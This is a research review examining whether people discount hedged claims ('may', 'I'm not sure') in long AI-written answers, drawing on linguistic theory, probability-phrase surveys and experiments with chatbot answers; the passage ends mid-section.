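# Whether human readers discount hedged sentences in long AI-written answers

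## What a hedge is and how to tell whether a reader discounts it

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may", "probably" or "I think". AI chatbots use hedges, as people do. A chatbot's answer to a question about a medicine or a court case can be many paragraphs long, with dozens of factual claims, some of them false. If the chatbot hedged its less certain claims and stated the rest plainly, readers could tell which ones to doubt, provided they noticed the hedges and took them seriously. Researchers disagree about whether readers notice hedges and take them seriously.

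Chatbots have not always hedged much. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, describes a test that the Columbia Journalism Review ran in March 2025. ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short extracts. It answered wrongly 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Developers can train models to hedge more, but whether that would help depends on how the hedges affect readers.

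### Kinds of hedge

The term "hedge" comes from the linguist George Lakoff's *Hedges* (1973), which applied it to "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was interested in categories with blurred edges. A robin is clearly a bird, a penguin less so and a bat hardly at all, so one can give each animal a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The truth of a sentence with "sort of" depends on that degree. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or nearly true, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is fully a bird. Lakoff's list of hedges includes "technically", "more or less" and even "very", but not "probably" or "may".

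Peter van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, a philosophical essay on how hedging affects the evidence a speaker gives, contrasts "the corgi sorta splooted" with "the corgi splooted, I think" (a corgi that sploots lies flat with its back legs out behind). "Sorta" makes the claim itself less precise. "I think" leaves the claim unchanged but weakens the speaker's backing for it, and only this second kind of hedge marks a claim as uncertain. Writers on language models often treat the two kinds as one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), for instance, illustrates hedging language with "somewhat" and "possibly", one of each kind. The difference matters in an experiment because a reader who is fully convinced by "the drug is somewhat effective" may have read the sentence correctly, whereas a reader who is fully convinced by "the drug is possibly effective" has ignored the hedge.

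According to van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse*, a plain statement (a claim with no marker of certainty or uncertainty) signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true. A hedge such as "I think" replaces that signal with a signal of something weaker than knowledge. This is why "I don't know. But the monstera wilted" sounds contradictory, while "I don't know. But I think the monstera wilted" does not. It is also why "How do you know?" is a natural reply to the plain sentence but an odd one to the hedged sentence. Similarly, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces to the linguist Bruce Fraser the view that hedges let speakers adjust how far they commit themselves to the truth of a statement.

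Verbs ("I guess"), adverbs ("perhaps"), auxiliaries ("might") and adjectives ("possible") can all hedge a sentence, but they do not always do so. If someone asks "Do you think the monstera wilted?", the answer "I think it did" is not hedged, since the question was about the speaker's thoughts. A program that counts hedges by searching for words will therefore overcount them. Speakers can also hedge through a third party, as in "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted", which conveys less confidence than the flat statement without mentioning the speaker's own doubts. Van Elswyk does not count "don't hold me to this, but" as a hedge, because it limits the speaker's liability while the speaker still signals knowledge.

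Hedges differ in length and perspective. A hedge can be one word inside a claim, an opening clause ("I'm not sure, but"), or a whole sentence, in which case the reader has to guess how much of the following text it covers. Hedges can also be first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("it is not clear, but"). *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how to help readers handle uncertainty in long AI answers, lists the strength of an uncertainty cue, its perspective and the stretch of text it applies to as choices that researchers have examined.

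Disclaimers and confidence cues are easy to confuse with hedges. A disclaimer is a warning about a whole answer or system, such as a line under the chat window saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. It applies equally to every claim, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one more than another. A confidence cue shows a system's uncertainty with a number, colour or highlight instead of words and, like a hedge, can apply to a single claim.

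People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers hedge to be polite, particularly to someone of higher status, so a person who is quite sure can still say "you might have misunderstood this paragraph." A reader who thinks a chatbot's "might" is only polite has a reason to believe the claim despite the hedge.

### What probability a phrase stands for

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department planner asked a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planner and his colleagues had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds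 they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Kent wanted a fixed vocabulary in which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. Some colleagues resisted, arguing among other things that many readers take in only the general feel of a sentence and miss the writer's careful choice of odds. Kent conceded that this argument had force, and the second of the three views about AI answers derives from it. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

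The same pattern shows up in a far larger collection. Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz that drew more than 5,000 people and produced over 150,000 judgements. As Kucharski explains in *CAPphrase*, the page that documents the data, respondents first compared pairs of phrases and then gave each of 19 phrases a probability from 0 to 100%, in random order. Sean Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of answers from 5,174 respondents. Some of the results are these:

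| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

"Realistic possibility" had the widest spread, although it has an official meaning of 40–50% in the United Kingdom. The spread was nearly as wide for "may" and "might", which are probably among the most common hedges in factual text. One reader can take "may" as 20% and another as 60% without either having misread it, so it is hard to tell from a single reader's number whether that reader heeded the hedge. Experiments therefore have to compare averages across many readers.

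The quiz is a limited guide to how people read hedges in AI answers. The respondents chose to take part, and Thimons notes that they were mostly native English speakers and highly educated. They also judged phrases in isolation. *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty* (Herbstritt and Franke, 2018) cites earlier work in which interpretations varied more when the phrases appeared in context. Context also shifts the average interpretation. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are grave. For example, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two were equally prevalent.

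Herbstritt and Franke also describe how a hedge can lower a listener's belief even when its literal meaning sets no upper limit on the probability. "The next ball is probably red" is compatible with certainty, but a listener reasons that a speaker who was certain would have said "certainly", and concludes that this speaker was not. The amount of evidence matters as well as the odds. Someone who draws 8 balls from an urn of 100 and finds 5 red should say that the next "might" be red, while someone who finds 50 red among 80 can say "probably", though the proportion is the same.

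Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how language models use 115 uncertainty phrases with the values people gave them, based on an average of 336 ratings per phrase. Models often attached considerably less uncertainty to words like "possible" than people do. A reader who understands "possible" as people usually do would then doubt such a claim more than the model's record justifies. Adding more hedges doesn't necessarily increase doubt. Duan and colleagues cite 1995 work by Budescu and Wallsten in which listeners averaged several probability words in one statement into a middling value.

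The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) argues in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on four decades of work on these phrases, that even a perfect table of numbers would miss part of their meaning. He gave people two forecasts. Forecaster A said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and forecaster B said it was not quite certain that it would. Two thirds of one group thought B had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a second group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right, and two thirds chose A.

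"Possible" points towards an outcome and "not quite certain" points away from it, whatever odds they convey. Teigen tests for this direction by having people finish sentences. People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand, and "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons against one. The direction also affects decisions. People will try a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping but decline one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain". An experimenter who hedges with "it is uncertain whether" may well find a bigger effect than one who hedges with "possibly", and the two results need not conflict.

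Teigen also found that people trusted a plain statement ("Jack has two cars") more than the same statement with "it is certain that" in front. Mentioning certainty suggests that somebody had doubts. So the right comparison for a hedged claim is its plain version, because a version with "certainly" would make the effect of the hedge look smaller than it is.

### Belief, reliance, trust and confidence

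Studies of hedging measure different things but often use the same few words for them. *U-Lens* lists trust, confidence, perceived accuracy, reliance and agreement with the model among the outcomes that earlier work examined. Four of the quantities these studies measure need to be kept separate.

Belief in the claim is how likely the reader thinks the claim is to be true. Reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own, which an experimenter can observe without asking about trust. Trust in the source is the reader's opinion of the system, usually measured by a rating on a scale. Confidence in one's own answer is how sure readers feel about the answer they give after reading the system's.

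A reader's belief in an answer and their reliance on it can change separately. A reader who thinks a drug dose and a film's release date are each 70% likely to be right may repeat the date without a thought but refuse to rely on the dose, because a mistake could be fatal. Reliance figures tend to exaggerate changes in belief, since the reader has to say yes or no. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports reliance rates of 4% for answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". For the first group, readers' belief probably fell below the level they required before relying on an answer, which doesn't mean they gave those answers a 4% chance of being right.

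Trust in a source can rise while belief in its claim falls. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which confident speakers persuaded people at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong, while speakers who had hedged retained more trust. We therefore can't infer from a change in trust how hedging affected belief in the claim. Some researchers measure more than one of these outcomes. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues asked about a number and its source separately, and in 2024, Kim and colleagues measured both reliance on AI answers and trust in them.

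### The discount and the spillover

Van Elswyk argues that if a hedge signals something short of knowledge, it also changes what the hearer has good reason to believe. A reader should therefore believe a hedged claim somewhat less, and the question is how much less. For example, an AI answer might contain 40 claims, 30 plain and 10 hedged, and its reader might have no independent knowledge of the subject.

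| | 30 plain claims | 10 hedged claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that are true | 27 (90%) | 6 (60%) |
| Reader's belief if the answer had no hedges | 85% | 85% |
| Reader's belief with the hedges in place | 82% | 70% |

The warranted discount is how much less often the hedged claims are true than the plain ones in the same answer. Here, 90% of the plain claims and 60% of the hedged ones are true, so the warranted discount is 30 points. It depends only on which claims the system hedged. If the system had hedged claims at random, the warranted discount would be about zero, and a reader would be wrong to trust the hedged claims less.

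The discount is how much less the reader believes a claim when it is hedged than when it is stated plainly. Here it is 85 minus 70, or 15 points, which is half the warranted discount. The spillover is how much the hedges elsewhere in the answer change the reader's belief in the unhedged claims. Here it is 82 minus 85, or minus 3 points.

Measuring either one takes two groups of readers, one of which sees the answer with the hedges removed. A study that showed everybody the hedged version and subtracted 70 from 82 would understate the discount, at 12 points, because the spillover has lowered the baseline. It could also overstate the discount, because doubtful claims often look doubtful, and readers might have believed them less than the others even without a hedge.

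With the hedges, the reader's belief in the hedged claims is 10 points too high instead of 25, which is a clear gain. But belief in the plain claims is less accurate than before, at 8 points too low instead of 5.

Discrimination combines the two. It is the rate at which readers accept true claims minus the rate at which they accept false ones. Suppose 70% belief means accepting seven claims in ten. Of the 33 true claims in the answer, 27 are plain and 6 hedged, so the reader accepts (27 × 82% + 6 × 70%) / 33, or 79.8%. Of the 7 false claims, 3 are plain and 4 hedged, so the reader accepts (3 × 82% + 4 × 70%) / 7, or 75.1%. Discrimination is therefore 4.7 points. Without hedges it would be zero, because this reader would accept every claim at the same rate.

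The sum simplifies to a product:

discrimination = (acceptance of plain claims − acceptance of hedged claims) × (share of true claims that are plain − share of false claims that are plain)

The first factor, 12 points here, depends on the reader. The second depends on the system. It is the share of true claims without a hedge (27/33) minus the share of false claims without one (3/7), or about 0.39. A reader who applied the full warranted discount with no spillover would reach 11.7 points. A reader who accepted every plain claim and rejected every hedged one would reach 39. That is the most anyone could reach by going by the hedges alone, because three of the false claims carry no hedge and six of the true ones do.

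Hedges can help a reader discriminate between true and false claims and still leave the reader with fewer true beliefs. With the hedges in place, the reader accepts on average 5.3 of the false claims instead of 6.0, and 26.3 of the true ones instead of 28.1. Accepting 0.7 fewer false claims is worth losing 1.8 true ones if the claims concern drug interactions, but not if they are background reading.

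### Three views of what readers do

On the first view, readers believe hedged claims less than plain ones, much as they would in conversation. The discount should then be well above zero, with little or no spillover. In the strongest version of this view, the discount is close to the warranted one. Discrimination should also rise, as long as false claims are hedged more than true ones.

The second view is that readers overlook hedges, or notice them but soon forget them. The discount should then be near zero, or should appear in questions asked right after reading and fade later. Spillover should also be near zero, and discrimination should be about the same as for an answer without hedges.

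The third view is that hedges lower trust in the correct text around them. It predicts a clearly negative spillover and is compatible with a discount of any size. If belief in the plain claims falls as far as belief in the hedged ones, discrimination does not improve, and the reader believes less of everything, including the 27 true plain claims.

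## The view that readers discount hedged claims

The case for this view starts from how people interpret one another in conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the listener needs and asserting only what the speaker has adequate evidence for. Suppose you ask a colleague when the pharmacy closes. "It closes at six" would be more useful to you than "I think it closes at six", and no harder to say. If your colleague includes "I think", you can infer that they weren't in a position to leave it out, so their evidence is probably weaker.

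The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that people protect themselves against misinformation through "epistemic vigilance", assessing both who is speaking and how plausible the content is. But Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, cite research in which people accept plain statements by default, because believing is easier than doubting. They also cite the hypothesis that words about certainty make readers consider whether a sentence is true. If both ideas are right, a hedge lowers the reader's estimate of a claim and also prompts them to examine it, when they would otherwise have accepted it without thinking.

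The right discount depends on why the speaker hedged. In the earlier example of an answer with 40 claims, the chatbot hedged only the 10 weakest, and the warranted discount was 30 points. Now suppose it also hedges 10 of the other claims, 9 of which are true, out of politeness or to avoid blame. Of the 20 hedged claims, 9 + 6 = 15 are now true, or 75%, and the warranted discount falls to 15 points. So a reader who suspects a chatbot of hedging out of habit has good reason to discount its hedged claims less.

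### An experiment with medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether people discount an AI system's hedged claims. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. Three groups saw an answer to each question, attributed to a fictional search engine. The answers were lightly edited from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. They were two to four sentences long, included links to sources, and were wrong on four of the eight questions.

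One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everybody could search the internet or use any other source. The table gives averages estimated with a statistical model, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the first group.

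| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
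| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, and neither was significant. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

The last two rows, which Kim and colleagues present as exploratory, show that first-person hedges improved accuracy because readers accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers and just as many of its right ones. Discrimination (acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong ones) was 88.5 − 67.0 = 21.5 points without hedges, 38.0 points with first-person hedges and 28.8 points with impersonal ones.

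This accuracy gain is odd because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. Readers who merely accepted hedged answers less often would not have become more accurate, so they must have had another way to tell which answers were wrong. They could follow the links and search the internet, and the first-person group reported more searches of their own after hedged answers than after unhedged ones. The gain is therefore better evidence that hedges prompt readers to examine claims than that readers adjust their belief by the right amount.

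Within each group, confidence in the AI's answer was significantly lower when the answer was hedged, falling from 3.88 to 3.44 with a first-person hedge and from 3.95 to 3.65 with an impersonal one. Agreement fell significantly in the impersonal group, from 84.7% to 70.9%, but the drop in the first-person group, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

Impersonal hedges had the weaker effect between groups but the stronger effect on agreement from answer to answer. This is because readers who saw impersonal hedges agreed with the unhedged answers slightly more often than people who never saw a hedge (84.7% against 80.9%), which offset much of the drop on the hedged ones. Readers who saw first-person hedges agreed with the unhedged answers slightly less often (79.5%). The estimates come from separate models and nobody tested these small gaps, so they may be noise.

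Participants' explanations suggest that the gaps could be real. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group pointed to limitations of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (52% against 41%). A reader who thinks the system is limited has a reason to doubt its other answers too, unlike a reader who thinks one question was hard. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges).

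Most of the explanations fit Grice's account. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system hedged because it couldn't answer that particular question, for instance because it had found nothing reliable. Only a few thought it hedged to avoid liability or seem more human.

Hedging also made readers less accurate when the AI was right. An impersonal hedge lowered their accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% in those cases, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an impersonal hedge helps the reader only if the answer has less than about a 57% chance of being right. At that probability, the 11.7-point loss and the 15.2-point gain roughly cancel out (11.7 × 0.57 ≈ 15.2 × 0.43). For first-person hedges, the threshold is around 70%. A system that is usually right would therefore have to be selective about what it hedged.

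Two features of the experiment probably made the hedges more effective than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers dropped 252 of 656 responses for signs of automation or inattention, which left a careful set of readers. The hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened each plain answer, so hedged answers were less direct as well as less certain. About 90% of participants said they had noticed the hedges, but the question quoted an example of one, which made it easy to say yes.

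### Three levels of wording

Kim and colleagues compared a hedge with no hedge, but if readers treat hedges as evidence, they should also respond to how strong a hedge is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each person saw an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, or trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, but the experiment tested how people judged the answers.

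For 122 of the participants, the AI explained its answers in its usual way. The other 179 saw explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated certainty raised people's confidence in the answer, for all three models. The Bayes factor for each step was above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording had an effect than if it had none.

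The researchers also measured each model's own confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. This measure separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but people who read the usual explanations could barely tell them apart. UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* quotes Steyvers on this "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

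The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. The first three rows below give the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last three give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
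| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error: people, usual explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Right rated above wrong: model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Right rated above wrong: people, usual explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Right rated above wrong: people, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

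Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between people and models in telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence for the strong version of the view, which holds that readers discount hedged claims by about as much as they should.

But no participant used a system whose wording matched its confidence. Everybody saw a balanced mix of the three wordings, unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" where the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. They chose those cut-offs because they gave the best result on the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 20.3 points and the chance of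 rating a right answer above a wrong one was 65%. Both figures are still better than those for the usual explanations. Readers of a system that hedged reliably might learn to trust its hedges and respond more strongly than these participants did.

The explanations also differed in more than wording. Steyvers and colleagues produced the "not sure" explanations by asking the model to explain why it was not sure, so those explanations often contained reasons for doubt. In one example, the model wrote that it was not sure the answer was A and then gave the correct answer as D, so a reader who doubted A would be responding to more than the hedge. The researchers partly dealt with this in a further experiment with 81 people, for which the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound either more sure or less sure. The improvements were of a similar size.

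The main experiment also did not directly compare hedged sentences with plain statements, since its sentences ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Teigen found that claiming certainty can make a statement less credible than its plain version, so comparing hedged sentences with "I am sure" may understate the discount.

Length affected confidence too. Participants saw either the opening sentence alone (a median of 9 words), a short explanation (24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words). Their confidence in the answers rose with each increase in length, but the extra text did not help them judge accuracy. They rated right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistics moderately favoured no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and taking length as a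 sign of accuracy. A long explanation after a hedged claim therefore raises the confidence that the hedge lowers.

Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants, who could look things up, did become more accurate, even though the hedges they saw were random.

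### Stronger and weaker markers in four languages

Readers' belief could fall gradually as hedges express less confidence, without changing what readers do. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured reliance by letting people choose between using the AI's answer and looking the answer up later. The study extends two from 2024 by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues. It took its 60 hard geography questions from the first, *Relying on the Unreliable*, and its method from the second. Rathi and colleagues report that people in the second study relied on plain answers even more than on answers with strong markers of certainty.

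Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, who did half the task in English and half in the other language. Each item showed a question, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", and the first few words of a reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer. Online workers who reported advanced proficiency in each language had sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong. In every language, people relied more on strong phrases than on moderate or weak ones. They relied on strong phrases 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

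Japanese also stood out because the same people relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese than in English, including the weak ones. Rathi and colleagues describe this as readers "discounting" hedges, meaning ignoring them, which is the opposite of how this report uses the word. Their Gricean explanation is that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge in Japanese is weaker evidence of doubt, as in the earlier example of the chatbot that hedged half of its claims. The same reasoning could explain the high reliance on strong phrases, since a confident statement is stronger evidence of certainty in a language where people usually hedge.

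The phrases themselves may explain some of the difference, however. GPT-4o's most common weak phrases were ones like "it could be" in English, but mostly forms of "I think it is" in Japanese. "I think it is" sounds more confident, so readers may have relied on it more.

### "I'm not sure" against "it's not clear"

These experiments leave it unclear whether first-person or impersonal hedges reduce belief more. Kim and colleagues found stronger effects for first-person hedges when they compared groups. Oba and Berger, in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, found the reverse for recommendations from people. In one experiment, 400 participants read that a product such as a blender would be excellent, hedged with "I'd argue", "arguably", "it feels to me like" or "it feels like". First-person versions scored 4.86 for persuasiveness on a seven-point scale, and impersonal ones scored 4.38. In another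 study, a restaurant server's "I feel like this is an excellent choice" persuaded people more than "It feels like this is an excellent choice". Oba and Berger argue that speakers who say "I" attach themselves to the claim and so seem more confident about it.

The effect of claiming certainty can depend on the wording. In experiments by Teigen and Juanchich, people compared one expert's plain forecast of an election result with another expert's forecast that called the result certain. When the second expert said "it is certain", 70% of participants thought that expert more likely to be right than the first. When a different set of participants read "I am certain" instead, only 42% did. The change in wording had a similar effect on a forecast of sea level (69% against 42%) but none on an estimate of the distance between two towns.

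In a later experiment, 481 people each saw one version of a climate scientist's forecast of a temperature rise in Australia. On average, they put the probability of the rise at 65% after "I am certain", 69% after the plain statement and 74% after "it is certain". If "I" simply made a speaker sound more confident, "I am certain" should have produced the highest average.

A closer look at Kim and colleagues' figures resolves part of the conflict. Agreement was 74.8% with first-person hedges and 77.6% with impersonal ones, which was not a significant difference. However, when compared answer by answer, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more. The two kinds differed most clearly in willingness to use the system again, which measures trust in the source rather than belief in a claim.

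The wordings also differed in more than person. Every impersonal hedge in Kim and colleagues' experiment continued "but it seems like", whereas three of the eight first-person ones continued "but I would guess" or "but I'd guess that". Oba and Berger found that "guess" is much weaker than "believe". They had 111 people choose between two articles, one of which took longer to read but came with a recommendation from an earlier participant. When the recommendation was "This will be a great article" or "I believe this will be a great article", 63% in each group chose the longer article. With "I guess", 20% did. Based on Oba and Berger's own data, then, a first-person hedge should lower belief if it is weak enough. But "guess" can't explain the main result in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the word appeared only in correct answers, while first-person hedges improved accuracy mostly on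 incorrect ones.

The remaining conflict may depend on whether each phrase attributes the certainty or doubt to the speaker or to the evidence. "I am certain" describes a speaker's state of mind, while "it is certain" implies that the evidence settles the matter. In another of Teigen and Juanchich's experiments, a speaker told somebody the time, and participants judged whether the speaker had checked or guessed. When the speaker stated the time plainly, 70% thought the speaker had checked, compared with 38% for the impersonal claim of certainty and 28% for the first-person one.

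The same distinction applies to the hedges. "I'm not sure" implies that the system doesn't know but somebody else might, so it makes sense to look elsewhere, whereas "it's not clear" implies that the evidence is mixed, which reflects less badly on the system. Whether a blender is excellent is largely a matter of taste, so "it feels like" has little evidence to refer to, and it matters more that a person vouches for the opinion.

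This explanation came after the results, and no experiment here tests it by using both kinds of hedge on both factual claims and matters of taste. The speaker's expertise also complicates it. Teigen and Juanchich cite earlier work in which first-person statements were more credible mainly when experts made them. Oba and Berger also found that "I feel like" had a bigger advantage when the server was experienced. But the climate scientist was an expert too, and "I am certain" still did worst.

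The finding that "I believe" did as well as a plain statement matters more to the view that readers discount hedged claims than the dispute about pronouns does. Some hedges may produce no discount. But each group had fewer than 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a discount of 20 points.

The size of the discount also depends on who is speaking. When a trusted mechanic vouched for a used car, "almost certainly" persuaded people more than "it feels like" (4.88 against 4.53 on the seven-point scale). When the speaker knew little about cars, the two phrases were about equally persuasive (3.64 and 3.68). Grice's account predicts this, because the strength of a speaker's grounds matters only if the speaker is likely to have good grounds. So people who already distrust a chatbot may show little discount even if they notice its hedges.

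### Short answers with one hedge

All the experiments with AI answers used conditions in which a hedge is hard to miss. Rathi and colleagues' participants had only the hedge to go on. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedge opened a short answer and applied to the claim participants then had to judge. Steyvers and colleagues' longest explanations had a median length of 115 words, opened with the hedge and sometimes repeated it at the end. In each case, participants responded immediately and had no time to forget the hedge.

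The effect also looks smaller when readers had more information. Reliance in *Relying on the Unreliable* varied by more than 90 points between the weakest and strongest phrases, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a hedge before a complete answer with sources lowered agreement by 6 to 14 points. The two figures measure different things, and the first covers a much wider range of wordings, so the comparison is only suggestive. But each hedge in an answer with 40 claims sits among far more text than in any of these experiments, and most of the hedges fall in the middle of a paragraph, on claims the reader never asked about. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to longer answers.

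## The view that readers pass over hedges

A hedge in the middle of a long answer can lower belief in a claim only if the reader looks at it, takes it as a sign of doubt and connects it with the right claim. If readers completed each step for 80% of the hedges that reached it, only about half of all hedges would have any effect (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Suppose the warranted discount is 30 points, as in the earlier example, and readers apply it in full whenever they complete all three steps. The average discount would then be about 15 points. It would also be about 15 points if readers registered every hedge but applied only half the warranted discount. We therefore can't tell from the average discount whether readers miss hedges or underrate them, and we need evidence about how people read.

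### Whether readers look at the hedge

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded where 36 people looked on search pages that had an AI Overview, Google's short AI-written answer, above the usual links. Each person did ten searches on everyday questions, such as how much the average American gives to charity. They looked at the overview for 27 seconds on average, or 170 milliseconds per word, and at the links below it for 34 milliseconds per word, so they read the AI's text much more closely than the ordinary search results.

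Even so, 170 milliseconds per word is less than the length of a fixation, the brief pause in which the eye takes in text, which lasted about 232 milliseconds on these pages. That works out to 0.73 fixations per word, so at least a quarter of the words in a typical overview got no fixation, and more if people looked at some words twice. Someone one standard deviation below the average spent only 63 milliseconds per word, or about one fixation for every four words.

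Readers are least likely to fixate on short words such as "may", but they don't necessarily miss them, because people routinely recognise a short, common word while looking at the one before it. Allawati and colleagues measured the time people spent on each region of the page rather than each word, so their figures can't show whether people overlook hedges more than other words.

Readers also give less attention to the later parts of an answer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track the gaze of 59 paid online workers as they questioned chatbots about unfamiliar topics. On average, the workers looked most at the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of long ones. Individuals differed widely, with some reading steadily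 to the end and others barely reading the answer at all.

Ordinary users probably skim more than these workers did. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer. The researchers also dropped 24 of the original 83 workers for looking at too little of the text or writing a weak summary. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* describes a study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk in which the median user scrolled through 30% of an overview. The Decoder gives figures that seem to come from the same study: 54% on phones, 29% on desktop computers, and about 31 seconds spent in the overview.

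If an answer's 40 claims were spread evenly, a reader who stopped 30% of the way down would see about 12 of them. This is weaker evidence for the view than it seems, because a reader who never reaches a "probably" in the sixth paragraph never reaches the claim it hedges either. Skimming misleads readers only when they take in a claim without its hedge. They could skip over a "may" while reading the rest of the sentence, which scroll data can't show. They could also miss a hedge that is separate from the claim, such as one in a closing paragraph about the limits of the evidence. Most desktop users would have stopped reading long before that paragraph.

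Chang and colleagues' data might help show whether readers skip words like "may". They recorded which character each worker was looking at about ten times a second and published the results. Researchers could use these to compare how often people looked at hedges and at the surrounding words, although a webcam may be too imprecise to distinguish adjacent words.

### Whether readers take the hedge as a sign of doubt

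Readers may notice a hedge and still not take it into account. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) describes four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines, such as "being breast fed makes children behave better", by how far one thing caused another.

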